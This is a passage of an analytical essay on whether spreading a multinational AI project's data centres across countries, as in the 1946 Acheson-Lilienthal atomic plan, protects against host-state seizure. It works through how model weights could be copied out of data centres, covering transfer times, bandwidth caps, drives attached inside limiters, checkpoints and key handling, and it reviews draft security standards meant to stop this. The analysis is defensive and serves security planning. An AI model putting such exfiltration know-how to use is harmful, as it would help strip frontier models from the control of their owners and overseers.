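# Copyable Model Weights and Algorithmic Secrets: Can Spreading AI Sites Across Countries Guard Against Seizure?

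## The atomic plan to balance plants, and the AI assets it would have to cover

Geographic balancing means spreading jointly owned facilities across several countries, so that no country gains a decisive lead by seizing the ones on its own territory. American planners worked out the idea in early 1946 while looking for a way to put atomic energy under international control, but governments never adopted it. It matters again because some researchers now want similar control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and any AI project owned by several countries has to put its computers in some country's territory.

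*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Emery-Xu and colleagues, explicitly revives the 1946 concept of international control. Authors in this literature also note that AI is largely software, while atomic energy depends on ore, plants and metal, which complicates the comparison.

From here on, "host state" means the country where a jointly owned site stands, and "seizure" means a host state taking a site or its contents against the owners' rules, by force, legal order or covert copying. Covert copying was hardly a concern in 1946, because nobody can secretly duplicate a stockpile of plutonium.

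### The plan of 1946

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee on atomic energy under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee recruited five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority (a federal power and development agency), chaired the group, which also included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. They toured the bomb project's sites at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, worked on little else for seven weeks, and delivered their proposal in March. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, followed Oppenheimer's lead on the central point, according to the Department of Energy's short history, *Negotiating International Control*.

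The consultants had concluded that inspection alone would fail. A reactor that produces power can also produce plutonium, and they did not believe inspectors could reliably stop a determined government from diverting it to bombs. So they proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own and run everything that led towards a weapon: the uranium mines, the enrichment plants, the plutonium reactors and the research on explosives. Countries and companies would keep the safer work, such as medical tracers and small research reactors. This would make violations easy to recognise, because if only the Authority could mine uranium, anyone else's uranium mine would break the rules, whatever its owner intended.

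The Authority's own plants would still stand inside some country, and the consultants did not think the Authority could hold them against the host's army. A United Nations guard would be "little more than a token", they wrote. They proposed writing a siting plan into the Authority's charter. If one nation seized the plants and stockpiles on its territory, other nations would have similar ones on theirs, so the seizure need not leave them behind. The consultants illustrated the problem with their own country. Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos were all in the United States, so other nations could rely only on American good intentions or on secret atomic programmes of their own. Host countries for the dangerous plants would therefore be chosen on strategic grounds, though a host could still choose where within its borders the plant went.

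The protection depended on two conditions. First, seizure had to be a clear signal of warlike intent. The consultants placed great value on signals that the public could grasp at once, such as a government expelling an international agency from a plutonium plant. Second, the remaining nations, alone or together, had to keep enough to respond and have time to do so. The consultants estimated that a seizing state would need a year or more to produce enough weapons from the captured facilities to influence a war.

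They meant to build that delay into the system. The Authority would keep its stockpiles small and design its plants to be as hard as possible to convert to weapons production. Where it could, it would also "denature" fissile material, mixing it so that nobody could use it in a bomb without further difficult processing. For one type of power reactor running on denatured fuel, the consultants guessed that it would take two or three years to go from diversion to a small number of weapons. Siting was thus one part of the defence, and it depended on the physical work of making weapons being slow.

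The plan was never tried. Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, presented a version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, adding a demand for punishments that no Security Council member could veto. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto and abstained when the proposal came to a vote on 31 December. According to the Department of Energy, the plan was dead by early 1947. Geographic balancing therefore has no track record, but we can check whether its premises hold for AI.

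### Knowledge and facilities

The siting plan in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* balanced plants and stockpiles, but made no attempt to balance what people knew. In the last part of the report, the consultants divided the American monopoly into "knowledge, and physical facilities", and they expected the United States to lose both. An authority can schedule the transfer of plants, build matching ones elsewhere and count the results. The consultants wrote that knowledge, by contrast, "will become general". Their plan required it to spread, because the Authority could not run reactors without knowing how, and they thought that in the long run international control could not coexist with atomic secrets.

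This looks reasonable in light of the consultants' estimate of what the knowledge was worth. If a rival government received the theoretical part of the American secrets, it could drop some unworkable approaches, settle certain design features early, and run several stages of its programme side by side instead of one after another. The consultants said they could give no reliable figure for the time saved, which might be insignificant or might be "a year or so". Acheson's committee, whose members included General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, gave a similar estimate in its covering letter. It said the first round of disclosures might save as much as a year for a nation otherwise able to arm itself within five years, but would save little for a nation on a slower schedule.

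In either case the rival would still have to produce the weapons, which the consultants expected to take many years even if it knew all the theory. It would also lack the practical know-how that they thought came only from doing the work, so they could tell an American audience that disclosure was tolerable. If the scheme collapsed halfway, the United States would still have its plants, and its position would "depend upon material things".

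As a rough check, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, about three and a half years after the consultants reported and before the 1950–1953 window that American intelligence had estimated in October 1946, according to a CIA history. Espionage helped. The November 1950 newspaper story *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* reported an interview in which Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said the spy Klaus Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, also estimates that Soviet intelligence-gathering sped up the bomb by a year or two.

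The comparison is imperfect because the 1946 estimates concerned limited disclosures, mostly of theory, while Fuchs had worked on the bomb and, in Dean's words, "knew all about it". But the numbers support the consultants' reasoning, since even a well-placed spy seems to have saved the Soviet programme only a year or two, and the Soviets still had to make their own plutonium.

### What an AI project would own

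A joint AI project would hold at least three things that a host state might want: model weights, algorithmic secrets and compute.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Today's leading models are neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple connected units, and each weight is the strength of one connection. At the start of training, the weights are more or less arbitrary and the model is useless. The training software gives the model an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, and the model makes a prediction. The software then measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to improve similar predictions.

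Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that this main stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further rounds, called post-training, refine the same weights for particular uses, for instance by rewarding good answers. The data, labour and computing power needed to develop a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a file that, together with the code that runs it, makes up the model.

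Running the model, which engineers call inference, uses the weights without changing them. A computer loads the weights into its chips' memory, turns the user's question into numbers, and combines those numbers with the weights layer by layer to produce an answer. Unlike the plutonium in a bomb, the weights are not used up, however many questions the model answers. A data centre that runs a model ordinarily has all of that model's weights on its machines, which matters when choosing sites.

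Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods and know-how for building or running better models, such as a more efficient training procedure or a new way of cleaning data at scale. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call them algorithmic insights in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND. Methods that everyone in the field already knows are not included.

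Compute means the chips on which developers train and run models, and the power and buildings those chips need. Compute is the AI asset most like the atomic plants of 1946, including in how unevenly it is spread across countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

The effect of taking one of these assets depends on whether it can be copied. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) describes computing hardware as a rivalrous physical good, meaning that while one country holds a chip, nobody else can use it. The paper contrasts hardware with training data, algorithms and trained models, which many people can hold at the same time. From here on, a copyable asset is one that can be duplicated whole at little cost while the original stays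 where it was.

| Asset | Kind | What a host gains by taking it at one site | Closest counterpart in 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Physical | The chips at that site and no others | Reactors and separation plants |
| Model weights | Copyable | Possibly the complete model | None that fits well |
| Algorithmic secrets | Copyable, though some exist only in people's heads | Whatever the site's files and staff can reveal | Theory and practical know-how |

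Weights, in the middle row, are the hardest to place. They take an enormous industrial effort to produce, so under the 1946 scheme they should sit with the stockpiles, among the things worth balancing, yet they can be copied like knowledge. The files can run to terabytes, but copying them would be trivial for someone with unthrottled access, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* Sastry and colleagues find the comparison between chips and uranium useful but accept that it doesn't extend to weights; in Hatz's summary, the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

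The consultants could let knowledge spread because a government that had it still faced years of production. But a government that copies a set of weights already has the finished product. It does need chips to run the model, and how much that requirement protects the other partners is a serious question. But anyone who has the machines can use a weight file at once, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, whereas a stolen method is useful only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to apply it.

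AI planning already involves host states. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build advanced AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that such centres contain specialised chips, proprietary software, training data and model weights, and that local law may let a government compel the operator to hand over data. The Gulf sites put the same mixture of physical and copyable assets under another state's jurisdiction, although they are not the shared property of an international authority.

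A joint project that followed the 1946 plan exactly would give each major partner a data centre and assume that no host could get ahead by seizing the one it hosts. Is that assumption still safe when one site may hold the complete weights and much of the method? If not, can the partners make it safe again by dividing custody of the weights so that no host ever has all of them?

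## Why copying breaks the balance

### Dividing a stock and duplicating a file

Under the arithmetic behind the 1946 siting plan, if partners spread a divisible stock, such as plutonium, evenly over N sites in N countries, a host that seizes its own site gets 1/N of the stock and the others keep (N − 1)/N. With ten sites, the host gets a tenth and the others keep nine-tenths. This assumes the others pool what they have; if they don't, the seizing state has only as much as each of them. Each extra site reduces the share a host can seize, so partners who worry about one host can build in another country.

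If every site holds a complete copy of a model's weights, a host that seizes its local copy has the whole asset, however many sites there are. Adding a country no longer reduces what each host could seize, and it gives one more government the chance to seize it.

The partners would find full copies hard to avoid, because each site that runs the model ordinarily needs one. Training also creates copies. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the power to restrain AI, points out that developers train frontier models as many parallel copies on different chips and save numerous checkpoints (snapshots of the weights) during training. Even a project with a single site would therefore have many copies to guard.

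Duplication does have one benefit. If a host seizes the only site by force, the other partners lose the model, but with a second copy abroad they keep all of it. They don't need a working data centre in every country for that, since a backup in a vault would be enough.

### More sites, more exposure

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes the same trade-off for a much smaller secret, a cryptographic key. Keeping the key in one well-guarded place is most secure, but a single accident there can make it inaccessible. Keeping copies in several places protects against such an accident but makes a breach through hacking, betrayal or human error more likely.

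Each added site raises the chance that at least one copy gets out. Suppose each of N sites has a probability p of losing control of its copy in a given year, independently of the others. One site gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p, and all N do so with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one copy gets out is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table uses p = 2%, chosen only for illustration.

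| Number of sites | Share of a divisible stock at one site | Share of the weights at one site | Yearly chance that at least one site fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 20% | 100% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 10% | 100% | 18.3% |

The last column also applies to plutonium, but it matters much less there. Ten sites create ten chances of a seizure, but each seizure takes only a tenth of the stock, so the average share lost in a year stays at 2% however many sites there are. With weights, a seizure at any one site gives away everything.

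Independence is the weakest assumption here. The sites would probably run similar software on similar chips, so a flaw that opened one might open them all. The yearly risk would be 2%, the same as for one site, if all ten always failed together, and 20% if no two ever failed in the same year. Every other pattern falls between those limits, so 18.3% is close to the worst case for that value of p. Shared flaws would lower the figure, but they might also raise p, because attackers have more reason to look for a flaw that opens ten sites than for one that opens only one.

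The formula also treats hosts as identical, but some are riskier than others. If four hosts each carry a yearly risk of 0.5% and the fifth carries 10%, the combined risk is 11.8%, most of it from one country. Under the 1946 plan, an unreliable host could seize its own one-fifth share, whereas if every host has a full copy, the whole project can be no safer than its least reliable host.

### What the taker gains and what the others lose

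A country that seized an atomic plant would have gained the plant and its plutonium, deprived the other partners of both, and escaped joint control over what it held. If a country copies a model's weights, the other partners still have the model and can go on using it. (If the host also seizes the building, they lose its chips, but chips can be divided, so the earlier reasoning about balance still applies to them.) The country that copies the weights therefore gains parity in weights and freedom from the shared rules, but not a monopoly.

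The gain can still be very large. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* calls the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), which examines a scenario of stolen weights, quotes RAND's judgement that a thief could in some cases use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. A country with no comparable model would gain a frontier model this way. A full partner in a joint project, however, may already have been using the model every day. It would mainly want a private copy so that it could run the model without anyone else's logs or limits, or retrain it to remove its safeguards. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) describes such retraining as easy and inexpensive.

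How bad copying is depends on what the partners fear. If they fear domination by one state, copying is usually less dangerous than seizing plants, because it doesn't make anyone else weaker. The copy also becomes outdated. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the low end of that wide range, the other partners could match the copied model a year later with a third of the compute, or use the same compute to train a better one. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of an AI model varies continuously with its performance. The commentary allows that a breakthrough to superintelligence might change that.

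Parity is much less reassuring if the partners fear what somebody might do with the model. If it can help design a biological weapon, and the project's rules exist to prevent that use, the other partners' copies don't reduce the danger from a copy outside the project's control. A model that can automate AI research also may not become outdated in the way just described. Barnett argues that running such a model could drive rapid progress in methods without a large new training run. A host could then start level with its former partners and pull ahead, particularly if they kept following safety rules that it had dropped.

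They might drop the rules too, which would also be bad. A 2022 study by Stafford and colleagues, described in Hatz's review, models a technology race by combining the security dilemma of the nuclear arms race with features of patent races. It finds that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. If that applies to a real partnership, a copy that turns a comfortable lead into a tie could make everyone less safe, including the state that took it. The model can't show how large the effect would be, but it is a good reason not to treat parity as harmless.

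### No alarm, and nothing to hand back

The 1946 consultants wanted seizure to be a signal that nobody could miss. Sending soldiers into a data centre would still give that signal, but a host country can avoid it by quietly copying the weights instead.

Physical weapons programmes give outsiders much more to observe. Klyman and Piliero note that moving reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists across borders is relatively easy to notice. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors watched every truck that left a missile plant, as Uppsala University (2026) recounts, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Moscow kept its first bomb test secret, but American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters in the following days and weeks, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. Some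 senior officials in Washington still refused to believe the test had happened. The institute thinks AI is unlikely to offer an equivalent means of detection.

Nuclear inspectors also rely on accounting. If the records show 100 kilograms of plutonium and the store holds 92, someone has to explain the missing eight. Copying a file leaves the original intact, so an inventory would not reveal the copy. Testing what a country's AI can do would not rule out a copy either. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes the general point that evaluations can detect a capability but cannot prove its absence. So an inspector who finds no sign of the joint model in a host's ministries has not shown that the host lacks a copy.

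The partners would have some ability to detect copying. Miles Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, suggests that inspectors at the largest data centres could check that nobody sneaks weights out on thumb drives. But Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett also expects that a developer could extract weights from its own secure hardware much more easily than an outsider could. A host with its own people in the building would presumably have some of the same advantage.

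At a 2% yearly risk per site, five sites running for five years give roughly a 40% chance that at least one copy has got out. If the copying is covert, the partners will see no event that confirms or rules out a leak. An honest host can't prove that it has no copy, and a host that suspects the others has a reason to make its own copy as insurance.

Open withdrawal from a treaty, by contrast, gives the remaining members time to adjust if the treaty requires notice. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months' notice, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. A government that secretly copies the weights can stop following the rules without giving notice, while still attending the treaty's meetings.

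If a host returned a seized atomic plant, the owners could reoccupy it, measure what was missing and demand the rest, which would repair most of the damage. But a host that is caught copying weights and pressured into giving everything back can return the building, the chips and the original file and still keep a duplicate. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem, so even a state that had destroyed every copy might be unable to convince its partners. They also could not easily establish whether it had passed the file to a third country first. Stolen methods are at least as hard to recover, since some, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, can be passed on in a brief conversation.

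Copying also shortens the time for which a host must break the agreement. Under the 1946 plan, the other countries would have had a year or more to stop a state that seized a site. A host copying a model needs to control the data centre only until the copying is finished. Even a government that lasted a week could do this, and its successor could apologise and reopen the site to the partners while keeping the copy. Sanctions might still deter a host beforehand or punish it afterwards, but they can't undo the copying. The partners' best remedy is to build a better model and let the stolen one fall behind, which works only if the stolen one is not already too dangerous.

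### The published objection and the reply about chips

Critics have raised a version of this problem for several years against proposals to model AI control on nuclear control. They usually target an "IAEA for AI", an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Hatz identifies several works, including one by Chesterman in 2021, that object that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material.

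*The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) argues that AI is difficult, if not impossible, to contain because it is intangible, whereas bombs require special materials with measurable signatures, and inspectors can find the tiniest traces of them. A commentary in AI Frontiers likens the nuclear non-proliferation system to an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody else can get without them. Uranium and plutonium meet that condition, but technical knowledge doesn't because people can copy it indefinitely, and trained models are software that companies have commercial reasons to spread.

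Bomb designs can also be copied, yet few countries have nuclear weapons. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* explains that access to design information has often not been enough to produce a bomb, so its spread did not wreck the non-proliferation system. Published weights are different because they would let someone with moderate machine learning expertise skip the huge computation needed for training.

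Some of this criticism doesn't apply to a joint project, because much of it concerns models that companies release openly or sell widely, and the partners could keep theirs closed. But its central point weakens the case for geographic balancing more than the case for inspection. An inspection agency can monitor chips instead of models. A siting plan depends on each host holding only a fraction of the asset, and any host with a full set of weights has the whole asset.

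Defenders of the nuclear comparison reply that making a frontier model requires extensive physical infrastructure. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concedes that the trained model may be intangible but denies that the training is. If trends continued, a frontier training run in 2030 would use five gigawatts of power and tens of millions of chips, and governments could monitor it much as they monitor uranium enrichment. Governments could also exert control through the supply chain. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (a club of exporting countries) controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced AI chips have between one and three. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives the same nuclear range and notes that some chip steps depend on a single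 company, but Belfield helped write that paper, so the two should count as one piece of evidence.

The chip supply chain is concentrated, and Barnett still described the concentration as extreme in August 2026, but whether it will last is disputed. AI Frontiers calls it temporary, citing reports of large-scale smuggling and the strong incentives for Chinese firms to catch up. Belfield answers that the supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build, and that would-be competitors have failed to break several near-monopolies despite their high profits. Belfield is more convincing on new factories. Smuggling is a separate weakness, because having few manufacturers doesn't reveal where the chips they have already sold have gone.

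For a joint project, though, the reply applies mostly to the next model. Barnett says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while running it takes a single cluster of only a few. Control over chip production can therefore strongly influence who trains a successor. It can also limit how widely a host can run a copied model, but the host would still have the copy.

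## What a host state can take from a data centre

How easily a host state could make a working copy of a model depends on where in the data centre the weights are readable. Developers can encrypt the stored file so that nobody can use it without a secret key. But the chips have to calculate with the unencrypted weights, so the weights have to be decrypted somewhere between the disk and the chip.

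### From the disk to the chip

The weights reach a site over a network or on drives, and sit on storage servers as an encrypted file. A host that seizes the disks at this point cannot run the model, but it can keep the file. If it later gets the original key, by bribing an engineer or through a court order, it can decrypt its copy even if the partners have since re-encrypted theirs with a new key.

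To start the model, a server needs a decryption key from a key store. If the key store is in the same building, a host state that seizes the building gets both the encrypted weights and the key, although it may still need staff to approve the key's release. Partners who keep the key abroad can refuse to send it, but this only affects servers that haven't started the model yet. A server already running the model during the seizure has the key, so the host state can keep the model running by leaving the power on.

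A subtler host might wait for a routine restart and have one of its own machines pose as part of the site. To prevent this, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting frontier models, would require each chip to prove its identity and its software cryptographically before it receives sensitive data.

The weights file is next loaded into the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips that run the model. In an ordinary server, the main processor can decrypt the file before passing it on, so whoever administers the server can also save the decrypted weights to another disk. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the file encrypted until it is inside the accelerator, and having the accelerator block the rest of the server from accessing its memory. A host would then have to attack the chip itself. How well the chip would resist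 an attacker with a laboratory and plenty of time is a separate question.

A large model doesn't fit on one accelerator. If each has 200 gigabytes of memory, two terabytes of weights need at least ten, and in practice more, because the chips also need working space. One chip would therefore give the host at most a tenth of the model, but the rest is on nearby chips. The host needs only one complete copy, and a busy site runs many to serve more users. A site with 10,000 such accelerators could have several hundred complete copies in memory at once.

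Training sites also have checkpoints, which let engineers resume training after a crash. These can be much bigger than the finished model, because common training methods keep two running averages alongside each weight. If each of the three numbers takes four bytes, a model with 2 trillion parameters (individual weights) has a 24-terabyte checkpoint. The host can run the model without the averages, but if it also takes them and the training code, it can continue training from where the partners stopped. Backups are easier to overlook, because they may sit in spare storage long after the project has moved on to a newer model, and fewer people have a reason to check on them.

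A site that only runs models has less to take than one that trains them. It needs one finished version of the weights, with no checkpoints, training data or training code, and researchers have little reason to log in. RAND's 2024 report on securing weights points out that most uses of a model don't require free read access to all of its weights, so developers can put a copy-resistant interface in front of them. Restricting access this way is harder during training, when the machines keep rewriting the weights and researchers want to see what is happening inside the model. A training site also exposes more of the project's methods.

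A host that got past the encryption could take the complete weights from either kind of site. It would also need the model's architecture, the plan of how the layers fit together, but this is unlikely to delay the host for long. The servers that run the model also need the architecture, and RAND thinks a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

### Copying times and bandwidth caps

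A model with 2 trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, would take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second can transfer it in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. Storing two bytes per parameter would double the size and the time, and storing half a byte would halve them.

| Speed of the connection | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes |
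| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days |
| 0.1 megabits a second | 5 years |

The slower speeds explain why security engineers like to cap the rate at which data can leave. A site capped at one megabit a second could still send roughly 20,000 English words a second, enough to answer many users. An intruder who hijacked the whole connection would need about six months to get the weights out, and users would presumably notice that their answers had stopped. Using only a tenth of the capacity would be less obvious but would take five years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete.

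Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, so that it works even if nobody detects the theft. They acknowledge that the cap depends on the model being much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Video outputs would strain that assumption far more than text. They haven't settled on specific limits, which would vary with the model's size.

These measures slow a thief who has to use the connection, but a host with its own people in the building can attach storage on the inner side of the limiter, where the network has to be fast for the model to work. A portable drive that writes one gigabyte a second takes about 33 minutes to record 2 terabytes, and then somebody can walk out with it. Guards could search everyone who leaves, but a host government can replace the guards.

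A host state on the premises can take the drives, so a bandwidth cap does not protect the data on them. Protection depends almost entirely on encryption, because a drive is useful only if its data is readable.

OpenAI has itself moved a leading model by hand. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, a company representative arrived at Los Alamos in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of its o3 model. The briefcases come from Vox's reporting, but both parties have confirmed the installation. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that August that o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network earlier in the year. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, said in a recorded public discussion, *Using AI to Fast-Track Scientific Breakthroughs* (2025),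 that the company had installed a frontier model on Venado.

The laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet, as Vox notes, so OpenAI presumably can't supervise o3 there as it would on its own servers. The guards and briefcases protected the weights from thieves in transit, and the closed network helps protect them from hackers abroad, but neither precaution guards against misuse by the laboratory's owner, the US government. OpenAI evidently accepted that risk. A joint project would ask its members to accept the same risk from a foreign government, possibly one they regard as a rival.

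### Security levels that rank the attacker

Much of the vocabulary for weight security comes from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at a model's weights. It generally required evidence that someone had already used a method against a real digital system, but it also included some newer methods that most of the experts who commented thought likely, and a few that several experts vouched for without public evidence.

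The report then defines five security levels by the attacker each should withstand. Level 1 covers amateurs, Level 2 professionals looking for an easy target, Level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and Level 4 routine operations by the most capable state agencies. Security Level 5 (SL5) covers those agencies' top-priority operations. Thiergart and colleagues compare the SL5 attacker to 1,000 people with state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation.

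This ranking is sensible for a company worried about foreign spies, but it fits a host state less well, because the levels measure skill, money and accumulated access, whereas a host's main advantage is jurisdiction. A government with mediocre hackers may be a Level 3 or Level 4 threat to a data centre abroad, but at home it can send police into the building, arrest the administrators and order the electricity company to cooperate. These powers give it some of the physical access that a far more capable foreign agency would need years to acquire.

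The difference also affects who can provide security. RAND focused on measures that AI organisations can take themselves and excluded government action. A company can lock its doors, vet its staff and encrypt its files, but it can't exempt itself from the jurisdiction of the local courts.

### The SL5 draft and the government outside the fence

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1, from March 2026, focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips.

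The outermost measure is an air gap. The network used to develop, train and use protected models has no connection to any outside network. Inside that network are Weight Enclaves, smaller isolated networks that contain the weights and the machines that need direct access to them. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Research experiments that an AI model carries out itself run elsewhere on the closed network. The bandwidth caps apply at the boundary of each enclave.

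Dual authorization means that two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one of them must hold the highest of five clearance levels. The protected rooms normally have no windows, their shielding blocks radio signals, and at least two cleared people must be present at all times.

These measures would be a strong defence against foreign hackers or a lone dishonest employee, but several of them are much less effective if the attacker is the host government.

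The draft follows American rules for intelligence facilities, which require someone to respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its secrets. A quick response helps against a burglar, but the host's army would outmatch the guards, just as it would have outmatched the United Nations guard that the 1946 consultants dismissed as a token.

Dual authorization has a similar gap. Requiring two employees to approve an action makes bribery harder, but a government that can detain one of them can detain both. The rule would constrain the host only if one of the required approvals had to come from abroad. Thiergart and colleagues mention cryptographic split knowledge, in which each person holds only part of a secret, as one way to enforce dual authorization. A joint project could keep the parts in different countries.

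Vetting staff is even more awkward. Thiergart and colleagues warn that private background checks have inherent limits against attackers this capable, and that companies may need government help. At a joint site, the host government is best placed to investigate local employees, but it is also the government the other partners are worried about. The draft leaves open how to screen people who aren't US citizens to an equivalent standard, and they could be most of the workforce in a multinational project.

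Access to some of the best equipment also depends on a government. The US government and its contractors can use network encryptors that the National Security Agency has certified to a higher standard than the draft's minimum, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest that these may be preferable where the government cooperates. A joint project with American support might be able to get them. Its other members would then have to trust devices approved by one partner's intelligence agency, and some might prefer the weaker encryptors.

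The air gap would stop the other partners from monitoring a foreign site over the internet, a drawback that matters little to a single company. The partners could monitor the site from another facility on the same closed network, but that facility would have to meet all the same building and security rules.

Measures that work without anybody's permission depend least on the host's goodwill. Encryption still works after soldiers take over the control room, if the key is elsewhere or locked inside a chip. The draft lists erasing a chip's secrets as one possible response when the chip detects tampering. But Thiergart and colleagues say that current commercial accelerators fall short of what Level 5 requires, so a project that put its weights in an untrusted country today would rely on protection that doesn't fully exist.

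### One enclave, one building

The draft also makes it harder to spread a project across countries. Each Weight Enclave must be in a single facility. A company may set up enclaves in different places but may not connect them directly by network, and any transfer too large for the bandwidth cap must travel on encrypted physical media.

This is a minor problem for running a finished model, because a courier can carry the data instead, but it may make training one model across several sites impossible. Chips that train a model together calculate corrections to its weights and have to combine them repeatedly during the run. With 2 trillion parameters and two bytes for each correction, one full exchange is 4 terabytes, which would take 53 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. A conventional training run combines corrections many thousands of times. If a courier carried drives between countries once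 a day, a 100-day run would have only 100 exchanges.

Thiergart and colleagues accept that geographically distributed training may be infeasible under their rules, or may need very different methods. They speculate that reinforcement learning could work, with sites exchanging corrections daily on physical media. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training software adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that score well. Sites might be able to do much of that work separately between deliveries.

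The SL5 draft takes the opposite approach to the 1946 siting plan, gathering everything that touches the weights into one building to reduce the number of ways in. A joint project that follows the draft can build one enclave, which gives a single host access to the only working copy, or an enclave in each country, which gives every host a complete copy. It can't easily divide a working model among several countries, because the parts would have to exchange data continuously across boundaries where the draft is designed to restrict data flow.

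The rule isn't settled. Thiergart and colleagues list the security of long-distance connections as an open question and invite evidence on whether several encryptors in a row could protect such a link against a capable state. They also wrote for companies whose main fear is theft by outsiders. A joint project might reasonably decide that its hosts are the bigger danger and accept a less secure link between countries so that no host has the whole model, even though the link could give an outside spy a way in.

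In their design, the wider closed network outside the enclaves can include remote offices and other data centres connected by encrypted links. Researchers in several countries could therefore use a model whose weights stay in one of them. This would share the project's benefits more evenly, although the country with the enclave could still cut the others off.

### Centres that only run models

A site is easier to secure if it does no training. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes purpose-built Level 5 facilities for running finished models. The design strictly separates the parts of the system and connects them partly through data diodes, which physically allow data to flow in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most critical components behave as specified. Keeping each component small and single-purpose makes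 these proofs more practical.

RAND says builders could do this now with proven technologies, and recommends starting detailed design and prototyping. The centres would have limited connectivity, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access. RAND therefore recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and doesn't present them as a general replacement for commercial data centres.

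A partner in a joint project might accept those restrictions in return for a model that it could run at home. The site would hold no checkpoints or training code to lose, and fixed software would give a dishonest operator fewer opportunities. But the partners would still have to deliver a complete set of weights to the host's territory for every version of the model. Restricted access can also work against the partners when the host controls it. Foreign inspectors would need to visit regularly to check that nobody had altered the machines, and a host that wanted unsupervised access to the chips could delay the inspectors' visas.

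## Algorithmic secrets and the people who know them

A company can keep model weights inside a guarded building, but the people who make them still know how they did it when they go home. Thieves already target this knowledge. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that at least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen, and adds that there are probably many similar cases that aren't public.

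### Small enough to mention in conversation

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort algorithmic secrets by the stage at which developers use them. Their examples are all public now, but they still illustrate each kind of secret.

Training methods change how developers make the model. For example, researchers found in 2022 that, with the same amount of computing, a smaller model trained on more data could beat a larger model trained on less.

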